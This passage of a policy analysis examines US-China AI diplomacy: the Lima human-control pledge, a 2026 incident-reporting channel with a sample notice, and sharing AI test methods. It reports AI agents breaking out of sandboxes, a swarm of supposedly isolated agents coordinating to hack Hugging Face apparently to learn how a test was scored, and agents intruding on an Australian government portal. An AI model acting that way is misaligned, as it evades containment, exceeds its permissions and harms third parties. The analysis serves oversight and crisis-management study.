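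A pledge can also do harm. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who took part in the dialogue, said that diplomats had spent a lot of time on norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace. Because these are hard to verify, states ended up accusing each other of breaking them. The same could happen with human control, since a government could not disprove a false accusation without opening its command system to inspection.

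The Lima statement probably changed very little in how either country runs its nuclear forces. But the two governments gave up almost nothing to make it, and it provided agreed wording to build on, which they did not have on launch notices.

### Wider pledges

The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 may already have widened the pledge, since the major military operations it covers would include a nuclear strike. But the requirement to involve a human is weaker than human control and appears only in Bessent's account, so it does not amount to a Chinese reaffirmation of Lima. The May summit had produced a plan for AI talks, which the ministry announced without describing their scope.

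In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), written just as Trump was visiting Beijing, Tsinghua researcher Sun Chenghao still treats the pledge as a solid foundation. He thinks mutual transparency about nuclear weapons is out of reach for now, and he advises the two governments to deepen principles they already share before rushing into substantive military talks.

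He would first bring in the other nuclear powers, naming Britain, France and Russia, and take the principle to the UN. This would still be a statement of intent, and no country would have to disclose anything about its systems. Britain and France have already promised more, so only Russia would be making a new commitment. But if all five adopted the Lima sentence, the broader Western promise might fall out of use.

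Sun would also extend the principle to other strategic systems with "high deterrence potential". He does not name any and suggests that unofficial talks start by defining the term. A general promise would still be about intentions, but a list of covered systems would reveal a little more. It would show which of its weapons each government regards as strategic, and perhaps confirm that some of them exist.

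His proposal to go into more detail comes closest to addressing capabilities. He wants the two countries to break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps and identify the risks at each one. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so the aim would be to agree on red lines. For example, the two countries might allow software that filters radar data but prohibit software that sends a launch order.

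Officials could do much of this without describing their own systems. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed war games for the Brookings dialogue, wrote scenarios in which the country having the accident could have been either China or the United States. Governments could similarly work through an imaginary country's chain of command and agree on which steps need a human. They would need information about real systems only if one side wanted to know whether the other's met the standard.

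A pledge against AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, would extend the idea beyond nuclear weapons. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists cyberattacks and the protection of such infrastructure among subjects for cooperation, according to aisafetychina. In principle, this pledge would also be a statement of intent that both governments could sign immediately.

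But each side believes the other is already at fault. Biden complained in Lima about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, and Xi answered that there was no evidence. The white paper accuses "a certain country" of the same thing. A new pledge would therefore begin with the quarrel Lu described.

The words "AI-enabled" would make the dispute worse, because the victim would have to prove both who attacked and that the attacker used AI, which requires facts about the attacker's tools. Leaving the words out would be simpler, since a blackout does the same damage whether or not AI helped cause it. Attacks leave traces, so this promise is easier to check than the one on nuclear decisions. But a government that publishes its evidence may disclose its own capabilities by revealing how it detects intruders.

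The pledge would also not cover code that intruders plant in a network in peacetime but do not use. Both governments could keep the pledge while preparing to shut down each other's power grids in a war. Governments would find it much harder to sign a ban on planting such code, which would require them to give up something their militaries may want.

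## The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a bilateral channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Unlike the Lima statement, which gave officials no work to do, the channel will need staff. The agreement itself suits Chinese preferences about as well as the Lima statement did, since a promise to talk about incidents discloses nothing. An actual incident report would disclose something, and how much depends on details that neither government has published.

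### The American and Chinese texts

Each government again published its own version. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, Washington time. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints most of it, including the lines on AI. China released its text on 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the State Council's English wording, and Xinhua published a shorter statement.

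| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | "AI" throughout |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
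| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He wrote online that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but went back to "artificial intelligence" in the next sentence, which looks like a polite way of declining the new name.

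The name could matter if an official has to decide quickly whether something qualifies. In technical writing, superintelligence usually means a system far better than people at almost everything, which would exclude an escaped coding assistant. Trump evidently uses the word for the whole field of AI, but the White House applied it to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing any. "AI incident" is no more precise, since it could include a chatbot giving bad legal advice. The Chinese word for incident, *shijian*, which Caixin used in its headline on the agreement, can mean almost any event.

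The other differences in the table are small. On 28 September, China's Commerce Ministry said the deadline for the next round was the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. It also said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue.

A larger change happened before either text came out. In earlier talks, the two sides had discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Bessent spoke at the time of the need for more transparency between the two leading AI powers. The September lines on AI mention neither transparency nor notification. A notification mechanism would require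 a government that knows of an incident to report it, but a communication channel need not oblige anyone to use it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

### Why Beijing said yes this time

Berkowitz reports that Bessent had concentrated on the channel in the talks just before the summit, so the Americans were pushing for it. They had also pushed for a crisis hotline in November 2023, but Beijing gave no real answer. On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether the new mechanism mostly reflected American thinking. He neither confirmed nor denied it, according to UDN's *中美AI對話 陸外交部：應堅持發揮聯合國主渠道作用*. He repeated China's preference for the United Nations and said that it was also willing to keep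 talking to Washington.

Part of the explanation may be that the subject already worried Beijing. Li Yan directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-backed research body in Beijing. Writing for the Hong Kong news site HK01 after the summit, Li pointed to a series of incidents in which language models had overstepped their limits by breaking out of sandboxes (closed test environments) and finding security holes on their own to gain access to systems. Li proposed early warnings of risks, a system for notifying each other of safety incidents, and red lines for high-risk behaviour. This goes beyond the agreed text, because Li uses the Chinese word for formal notification (*tongbao*) where Caixin's headline has only "communication".

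The channel may also benefit China more than it appears to. The best-known escapes of 2026 involved agents from an American company, so for now China would probably receive more notices than it sent. The suspicion that safety measures make American commanders bolder also applies only weakly here, because laboratories that seal test environments badly don't do so because they trust a hotline to Beijing.

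### What November added

Two months later the channel had still not been set up. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the exchange of practices to cover both testing and "keeping human judgment firmly in command". As AI advances, he said, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management". According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he suggested that future talks could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state actors.

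*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP article in the Straits Times, predicted that Trump and Xi would bring the hotline closer to reality in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of their meeting on 19 November does not suggest that they did. According to Global Times (2026), which follows Xinhua, Xi spoke in general terms about safety risks and human control. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor the "minimum guardrails" that some coverage associated with the summit. Unless Washington publishes a text that Beijing confirms, the phrase is best read as a description of what someone hoped for.

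Xi said that keeping up the momentum depended on concrete action on what the leaders had already agreed. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now carry this out, so officials may be drafting procedures out of public view. But consultant George Chen thought that farm trade would progress more easily than AI or chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

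### Five things nobody has decided

Stephen Wu, who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that the real questions were whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". He asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

Different kinds of incident would need different people and messages. If someone steals an American model, Washington may well first suspect someone in China, so a message about the theft would be an accusation. A market crash would be a matter for financial regulators. A quick message could do the most good after an intrusion, because the victim may be deciding how to respond to what looks like an attack.

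The rule for what counts as an incident can itself expose capabilities. If it covered only incidents with models above a certain skill level, each notice would reveal that the sender had such a model and was having trouble with it. A rule based on effects avoids most of this. It could require a government to send a notice whenever an AI system run from its territory, acting without authorisation, has entered or damaged a network in the other country. Compliance would also be easier to check than with notices about model training, because the damage is on the receiver's networks, where the receiver has a fair chance of finding it. The rule's main weakness is that it exempts authorised intrusions, so a government that had ordered one would not report it as an incident.

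Bessent and He cannot answer notices themselves. Beijing is twelve or thirteen hours ahead of Washington, so one capital is usually asleep when the other is at work, and the channel needs staff on duty at all hours. A technical office, such as the emergency teams that both countries keep for computer security, could compare a notice with network records within the hour, but it could not speak for the armed forces or the intelligence services. An office close to the leadership could speak for them, but its staff could not judge whether a notice made technical sense. The most sensible arrangement is probably a technical desk that can wake a named political official.

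A reporting deadline is fair only if it starts when the sender discovers the incident. Russia and China follow up a missile launch with a second message within 48 hours, but they know to the minute when they launched. The operator of an escaped agent may not learn of the escape for days. A short notice soon after discovery, with corrections later, would be more useful than a complete one that arrives after the other side has made up its mind.

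Either government may decline to send notices if they can be used against it. The American head of the dialogue runs the Treasury, which administers US sanctions, including those for hacking. A Chinese official who reported that a Chinese company's AI agent had broken into an American hospital would, in effect, be giving evidence to the department that could freeze the company's assets. The two governments could agree to keep notices confidential, as China and Russia do with theirs, and not to treat them as admissions of fault. They could also promise not to base sanctions on a notice alone. That promise would offer limited protection, because investigators could use a notice to find other evidence, and Congress could impose penalties whatever the Treasury had promised.

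Finally, a government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it, which is partly due to gaps in domestic reporting law. The realistic rule for the channel is that a government must send a notice once it knows of an incident and inquire honestly when the other side asks about one.

### A draft notice

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, in a practice network that should be closed but has been left connected to the internet. The agent uses passwords from an old leak to get into the network of a power company in Guangdong, where it copies files for six hours. Engineers there see commands arriving from an American address and cannot tell whether this is an accident or preparation for a blackout. LaRoche, a researcher, had this kind of case in mind when he wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November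 that if agents reached sensitive infrastructure in either country, "it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that it was not under deliberate attack. AFP quotes him as calling a hotline "a step in the right direction".

The American government's notice might look like this.

| Field | Sample entry | Use to the receiver | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Entry Tuesday 02:10 UTC, last activity 08:25, discovery 12:00 | Engineers can match it with their own records | How fast the agent worked |
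| Systems touched | Two file servers; files copied, nothing altered or installed | Shows where to look and whether power supply is at risk | How far the agent got |
| State direction | No government body ordered the intrusion or has used its results | Rules out an attack, if the receiver believes it | Nothing |
| Containment | Company stopped the agent at 12:20 and sealed the copied files | Shows whether the danger is over | Very little |
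| Contact | Duty officer, company engineer, next update at 18:00 | Somebody to question | Nothing |
| Model | An unreleased model in testing | Hardly any | The company's unannounced work |
| Autonomy | Nobody chose the target; six hours without supervision | Supports the claim about state direction | How well the agent works alone |
| Method | A leaked password; no unknown software flaw | Helps close the way in | The agent's skills, perhaps a usable flaw |

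Guangdong needs the time, systems touched, state direction, containment and contact fields to rule out an attack, and a government could fill them in without saying much about the technology. The model, autonomy and method fields mostly describe what the company has built. A Chinese sender following its government's usual preference would leave those three out. Omitting the model would make almost no difference, because the victim does not need to know the name or size of the program that broke in.

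The distinction between the two groups breaks down for the entry on state direction. China should find this entry the easiest to send, because it only states intent. But as with the Lima statement, a sender could say the same thing if it were false. The sender could support it with the autonomy entry, which explains that no person picked the target. However, that entry also reveals that an American company has an agent that can find its way into a power company unaided. If the sender leaves it out, the other side has to take the denial of state direction on trust.

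The 2023 balloon incident is a precedent. On 3 February, while a Chinese balloon was drifting over the United States, China's Foreign Ministry said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course, and expressed regret. American officials called it a surveillance balloon, and a US fighter shot it down the next day. The ministry had given no details that would have let the Americans check its account.

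Stating the time of the incident and the systems touched can make the denial somewhat more credible without exposing much, because the victim holds half of the evidence. Engineers in Guangdong can compare the notice with their own records. The denial gains weight if the American list is accurate, and more if it includes a server they had not yet found. An attacker who wanted to come back would be reluctant to give up every way in, so a complete list is evidence of a kind that the Lima statement lacked. It isn't conclusive, since an intelligence service could admit to nine footholds and keep a tenth. A government that did this habitually could use the channel to pass off real operations as accidents, but each false notice would risk the credibility of all the later ones.

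Telling the victim how the agent got in, so that it can contain the incident, raises a similar difficulty. In the example, Guangdong only has to change its passwords. If the agent had instead used a previously unknown flaw in control software, the victim would need to know about the flaw to protect itself, but the same information would let Chinese hackers into every American plant that uses the software. Withholding it would leave the victim exposed and might convince it that the Americans are saving the flaw for later use.

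The company could avoid this by describing the flaw to the software's maker, which could then repair it for every customer. The government would give notice only that a repair is coming. This would delay the victim's protection by days or weeks, but it would keep the most dangerous detail out of a government channel.

An agent's autonomy is harder to report without revealing its capability. A sender could give only a yes or no on whether a person chose the target. That would provide most of the reassurance and reveal less about the agent's skill than the number of hours it worked alone. But however it is worded, the notice would still reveal that the sender's companies have agents able to do what it describes. An American company may lose little from this, because American laboratories advertise what their agents can do. For a Chinese company, or for either country's military laboratories,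 it might be enough to keep the notice from being sent.

Answering a notice also reveals information. If Guangdong's engineers reply that they had already detected the agent at 02:15, they show how good their monitoring is. If they ask about a server that the notice left out, they show which machines they watch. The receiver is therefore better off acknowledging the notice quickly and saying little else, which fits poorly with the idea of a conversation.

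### The draft against two real intrusions

Both intrusions involved agents from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. The better documented one struck Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an independent research group that tests AI models, investigated and reported on 26 August that some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had traded more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

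Neither government needed a channel for this, since both companies were American at the time. But imagine the same timetable with a Chinese victim.

- From 11 to 15 July there is nothing to send. OpenAI does not know, so Washington does not know.
- On 16 July the victim goes public. China now knows the times and the systems touched. The other entries are blank, and hundreds of coordinated intruders look more like an organised operation than a laboratory accident.
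- On 20 July OpenAI can supply most of the form. It knows roughly what its agents did, it has moved to contain them, and it can name a contact.
- On 26 August METR's findings make sense of the motive. The agents were in a test of hacking skills, and they seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored.

The draft assumes that the sender knows of an incident first. Here the victim did, so the draft would have been no use during the four days between the victim's announcement and OpenAI's discovery. The channel therefore also needs a form for questions, in which one government asks, "Is this yours?" and gives the times and addresses. On 16 July, Washington could truthfully have answered that no government agency was behind the incident and that officials were asking the companies, which would have been useful to know. It could also have told its companies which addresses to look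 for, and OpenAI might then have found its agents sooner.

Even that answer is hard to give. The person at a technical desk may not be cleared to know what the National Security Agency or its Chinese counterpart is doing, in which case a denial would mean little. The political official behind the desk would have to check before answering, and might have orders to lie about a covert operation.

The motive also makes it hard to keep the fields separate. Few people would believe that hundreds of agents broke into a company to find out how a test was marked unless someone explained the test. Explaining it means saying that OpenAI was measuring its agents' ability to hack, which is capability disclosure. OpenAI and METR have since published far more than that, so the American side would have revealed little extra by putting it in a confidential notice, at least once it knew. A Chinese company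 probably could not publish a comparable account without official approval, so two governments following the same procedure might send very different notices.

The Australian case is closer to the one LaRoche worried about, since the victim was a foreign government. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. The newspaper does not report when OpenAI found the intrusion or when Australian officials learned of it, so its article is not enough to judge whether a deadline that starts at discovery would have worked.

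The field for systems touched would have mattered a good deal here, because "data portal" could mean that an agent downloaded public material or that it reached the machines behind the public page. The field for state direction would have hardly mattered, because Australia is an American ally and has little reason to suspect an attack. In an incident with China, state direction would matter more than the systems touched. A Chinese official would read that field first but would trust it less than any other.

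### Will anyone answer?

China's three existing hotlines with the United States, for presidents, defence officials and space, have a poor record in emergencies. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. On 4 February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official for Asia, complained in 2021 that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room.

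Bad staffing is only part of the explanation. In 1999 and 2023 Chinese leaders knew that the Americans were calling and refused to talk, to show anger over something the United States had done. An American agent in the Guangdong grid would give Beijing the same motive, so the line might go unanswered in the kind of incident it was set up to handle. A Chinese duty officer is also unlikely to say anything of substance before the leadership has settled on a position, which takes time in a crisis.

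China's military has sometimes answered US calls. General Mark Milley, then the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate in 2021 that he had called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Li took both calls. They are weak evidence about emergencies, because staff had arranged them in advance and China was not angry over a recent incident. But they do show that Chinese commanders will listen when the message is a reassurance. A notice about an escaped AI agent is also a reassurance, although it has to begin by admitting the escape.

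Written messages help here because they give both sides time to translate and think, as the typed messages on the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow did. A written notice mostly serves its purpose if someone reads it, and Chinese leaders could read it while publicly refusing to speak to Washington. But a question such as "Is this yours?" is useless without a reply, and a government that ignores it will look guilty whether or not it is. The agreed procedure could therefore require an automatic receipt and a short holding answer, which a duty officer can send without permission, saying that the government has the question and is looking into it.

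After the September summit, the two governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A military crisis line would probably work better than the AI channel if an armed drone malfunctioned near the other side's ships, since trade officials cannot reach the captain. Keeping the two separate protects the AI channel from being cut off when Beijing suspends defence contacts, as it did in August 2022. But the AI channel then depends on the trade talks, and the trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027.

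To check early on that the channel is staffed, each government could send the other a test message every month, at an hour of its choosing, and record how long the other takes to confirm receipt. Neither would have to disclose anything about its AI systems.

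## Exchanging test methods, not test results, between unequal powers

An incident notice reaches the other government only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri, in his November essay for Caixin, calls the incident channel a good first step and argues that the talks should turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The two governments are already close to that subject, since Bessent expects them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging practices suits Chinese preferences much better than exchanging test scores, because practices mostly reveal policy.

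Whether exchanging test methods is worthwhile depends on how much of the safety benefit remains when countries don't share the results, and on whether a country with more chips and one with fewer can follow the same rule without either considering it unfair.

### What would change hands

A government can test whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon by recruiting people with no training in biology. It gives half of them the model and the other half only the internet, then sets both groups the same harmless laboratory problem. Specialists mark the answers without knowing who had the model. The table separates what two governments could tell each other about such a test from what each would probably keep to itself.

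| Item | In the biology example | Share or keep | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Developers must test for help with biological weapons | Share | What the government worries about |
| Terminology | What counts as an "amateur" and as "help" | Share | Almost nothing |
| Test protocol | Two groups, one problem, blind marking | Share | How skilled the testers are |
| Release criteria | Extra safeguards if the group with the model does clearly better | Share | How much risk the government accepts |
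| Scores | The group with the model did 40 per cent better | Keep | How good the model is |
| Model details | Size, training data, computing power | Keep | How the developer built it, and perhaps on whose chips |
| Failures found | A phrasing that got past the safeguards | Keep | A way to attack the model |

Keeping failures private harms safety more than keeping scores private does. If Chinese testers discovered that models which refuse a dangerous question in one language will answer it in another, American developers would want to know the same day. The testers could share the general pattern without revealing the exact wording or naming the model. This works for weaknesses that many models share, but not for a flaw in one company's safeguards, which nobody can fix without knowing which company has it.

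### Experts who do not bargain

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, sets out a fairly complete plan for such an exchange. Mark MacCarthy teaches at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander is a former American diplomat who has also worked for the Chinese company Tencent. They want technical experts from government agencies in both countries to meet regularly and share information, plans and research on assessing AI models and reducing their risks. The two sides would not trade concessions.

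One proposal is to start with a few risks that engineers can treat as technical problems: AI models helping with cyberattacks, AI models helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures, such as defective code, that are serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. Experts from both countries would compare test protocols, methods of red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and ways to reduce the risks, such as techniques for keeping a model inside a safe environment. Either side might also promise to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened.

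MacCarthy and Schonander take the word "parallel" for this arrangement from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. Each country adopts tests because it already thinks them sensible, not because the other has agreed to adopt them, and tells the other what it is doing. MacCarthy and Schonander interpret the Lima statement the same way, arguing that the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each had its own reasons to follow. Red lines and limits on releases might come later, once there is a minimum of trust.

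Other Americans have asked for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the dialogue could become a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both unrealistic for the next phase.

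They would also keep chip export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and would not press China to restrict its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, and Beijing would see such pressure as a way to hold its companies back. Access to American models became contentious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown security flaws in software and gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their systems. The group included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

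The ban on bargaining protects both sides, because Chinese officials cannot ask for chips in exchange for a test protocol and American officials cannot ask for test scores. But the official dialogue is tied to the trade talks, so the experts would need a separate working group.

Both sides would also have to send experts. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Geneva meeting of 2024 drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical people and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) also concluded that the official talks had produced modest results. Camp and Bachman work at Sandia National Laboratories, which serves the US nuclear weapons programme, and they recommend bringing more scientists into unofficial dialogues, with a key role for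 American national laboratories, including Sandia. The advice is self-interested, but it has some merit because weapons laboratories employ people who can recognise a dangerous answer about nuclear physics. However, Chinese officials might suspect these people of coming to gather other information.

The plan's weakness is that a delegation that gains nothing by sharing more may bring only what its government has already published. So it helps to know how much the published positions have in common.

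### What 44 documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which they collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. These included national regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. Reading line by line, they labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed, using a classification adapted from Georgetown University. Two of them then separately graded how far the two countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion. They did not calculate how consistently different readers had labeled the passages, so the grades rest on their judgment.

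An overlap counted as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. Only four topics had strong overlap. Both countries worry that users know too little about the AI systems they deal with and that these systems are unreliable. Both also favour using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, officials and outside experts together to discuss it.

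Model evaluations, adversarial testing (red teaming), external audits and dangerous capabilities all had moderate overlap. Disclosure to third parties and formal risk assessments had weak overlap. So the two countries agree that users deserve an explanation, but agree much less on what developers should tell anyone else. This is consistent with Chinese reluctance to disclose capabilities, but the weak overlap alone doesn't show which country is reluctant.

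The differences over dangerous capabilities matter most for an exchange of test methods. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, tests models on hazardous chemicals under the heading of content security, alongside gambling and pornography. Its testers check whether the model produces forbidden text. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model adds to what a would-be weapon maker could already do with the internet.

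The same model could pass a test for forbidden content and fail a test of how much it helps someone cause harm, or the reverse. A model that recites a textbook page about a poison has produced forbidden content, but it has given little help to anyone who could find the page in a library. A model that corrects an amateur's laboratory technique without naming a dangerous substance may have helped a great deal, even though a content filter would catch nothing. If the two governments exchanged scores without first agreeing on what to test, "safe" would mean different things in their reports. Agreeing on terms and protocols is therefore useful even to people who would rather see the scores.

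China's position was shifting even while Siddiqui and colleagues were working. In 2024, a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, though a later draft dropped it. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cited Sheehan's view that China seemed to be taking AI risks more seriously, after a key technical committee published a realistic account of weaknesses in Chinese models. Siddiqui and colleagues' American material is more out of date because it draws heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked, although they expect some continuity in American interests.

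They advise splitting the subject between forums. Governments should discuss national security themselves, including which capabilities to test for and how to keep dangerous models from private groups. Separate talks on technical standards, perhaps in the International Organization for Standardization, should leave out national security and focus on the safety of commercial products, such as their reliability and resistance to tampering. Their reason is that companies from both countries increasingly sell AI abroad.

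Their evidence suggests two more reasons. The documents agree most on reliability, and Washington already tolerates contact on standards, since the Biden administration made exemptions that let American companies work on them with Chinese ones. An engineer might need a lawyer to attend a meeting about cyberweapons, but could attend one about defective products without one.

The division is less clear in practice, because a tester who tries to trick a shop's chatbot into giving discounts may use the same techniques as one who tries to get weapons advice out of a frontier model. Standards experts could keep weapons off the agenda, but some of what they taught each other would still apply to testing for weapons risks.

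Release criteria pose a different problem because Washington may have few of its own to share. China requires providers of certain generative AI services to file security assessments with its internet regulator. In the United States, the detailed thresholds come mostly from companies' own safety policies. Trump signed an executive order in 2026 that set up a framework for companies to work with the government on model risks, but in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. American officials could describe what OpenAI and Anthropic do before a release, but they would find it harder to promise that the companies will keep doing it.

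### Equal in what?

Both governments like the word "reciprocity". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Chinese summaries of the September summit used it, and Bessent used it in his November speech. But a rule that treats two countries equally in one way can be very lopsided in another.

- Equal numbers: both sides do, or hand over, the same quantity of something.
- Equal ceilings: neither side may go above the same maximum.
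- Equal triggers: the same event obliges either side to act, however often the event occurs.
- Equal procedures: both sides carry out a task in the same way. This is procedural reciprocity.

In this example, state A makes 12 large training runs a year, state B makes 3, and neither publishes its figure. (A training run is the long computation that produces a model.) The next table applies one rule of each type to both states.

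| Type | Rule | What it binds | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | Each side describes three of its runs a year to the other | B must describe every run; A describes a quarter of its runs and can choose which | All of B's work, though A can't be sure of that; a sample of A's |
| Equal ceilings | Neither side makes more than six runs a year | A must give up half its runs; B may double its own | Nothing, until someone checks the count |
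| Equal triggers | Each side notifies the other before every run | Both, though A writes four times as many notices | 12 against 3, with dates |
| Equal procedures | Each side tests every finished model by a shared method and keeps the results | Both, in proportion to what they build | The method |

The effect of requiring equal numbers depends on the number chosen. If each side had to describe five runs, B could not comply, and in explaining why, it would reveal to A that it had made fewer than five. If each side had to make the same number of runs, A would have to cancel some or B would have to find chips for more, and it is hard to imagine either side signing.

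The level of a ceiling determines how much each side gives up. A ceiling of 12 runs requires no change from either side this year and lets B quadruple its output. A ceiling of 3 takes nine runs from A and prevents B from catching up. If A refuses every ceiling below 12 during negotiations, B can also guess roughly how many runs A makes.

Equal triggers have the same flaw as any duty to report large models, since each side can count the other's notices. Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily help B. If four of A's runs exceeded the new threshold and none of B's did, B would send no notices, and A could infer, assuming B reports honestly, that B had not built anything that large.

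The shared test procedure hides the count only because neither side has to notify the other when it uses the procedure. If the two governments also had to report each completed test, they would be back to an equal trigger, with 12 reports from one side and 3 from the other. Some of the count is already public because companies announce the models they release. Failed runs, runs still in progress and military runs stay hidden.

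### When the leader has more to hide

In the invented example, B wants to hide its weakness. China likely has a similar worry about chips, and some Chinese analysts concede that the country trails in hardware. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) quotes Chen Jing, of a Beijing research institute, who credits the United States with advantages in advanced chips, foundation models and capital. But A also has secrets, and it would have to open far more of its activity under a rule that relies on counting or inspection.

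*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a future in which an American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work. In this scenario, the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and China fears that the Americans will use the system to build something far more capable than any human. China threatens war if the work continues. To avoid war, the two governments agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. The monitoring is mostly one-directional because China has few chips.

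Scher and Thiergart set the story in early 2026 and offered it as a possibility, not a forecast. No such crisis happened, but the reasoning also applies to smaller agreements. If inspectors had to visit every large run, they would make 12 visits to A and 3 to B, and officials in A would complain about espionage. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the deal might also give China the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. The leader would then be both opening its laboratories and compensating its rival, so both sides would have to be very frightened to agree.

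A similar imbalance already exists in test results. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it without asking anyone. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation which found that one such model, Kimi K2.5, is less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making bioweapons. Chinese testers cannot examine the best American models this way, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the parameters. In July 2026 the US government was still restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users.

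Beijing would therefore learn more than Washington from a swap of scores for released models. China would also have plenty to lose from sharing scores for unreleased and military models. But American officials who push to exchange results should expect resistance at home, and leaving the results out suits them better than they may admit.

### The gap stays where it was

After a year of shared testing, A has still made 12 runs and B has made 3. If B is short of chips because A will not sell them, B's officials may reasonably doubt that the arrangement was reciprocal. B may even pay more per run. If each side's testing laboratory costs $24 million a year regardless of use, A pays $2 million per run and B pays $8 million.

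China would probably gain more from the exchange than the United States. Chinese testers have focused less on weapons and more on political content, so China would receive methods it had not fully developed, and copying a test takes less work than inventing one. The danger is also no smaller for the weaker side, because a pathogen that someone in a third country makes with help from an American model can kill people in Shanghai.

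A would not agree to much else either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve AI talks, according to The Straits Times. A measure that threatened the lead would lose that support, so A is willing to take part because the exchange preserves its lead, which is also what B resents.

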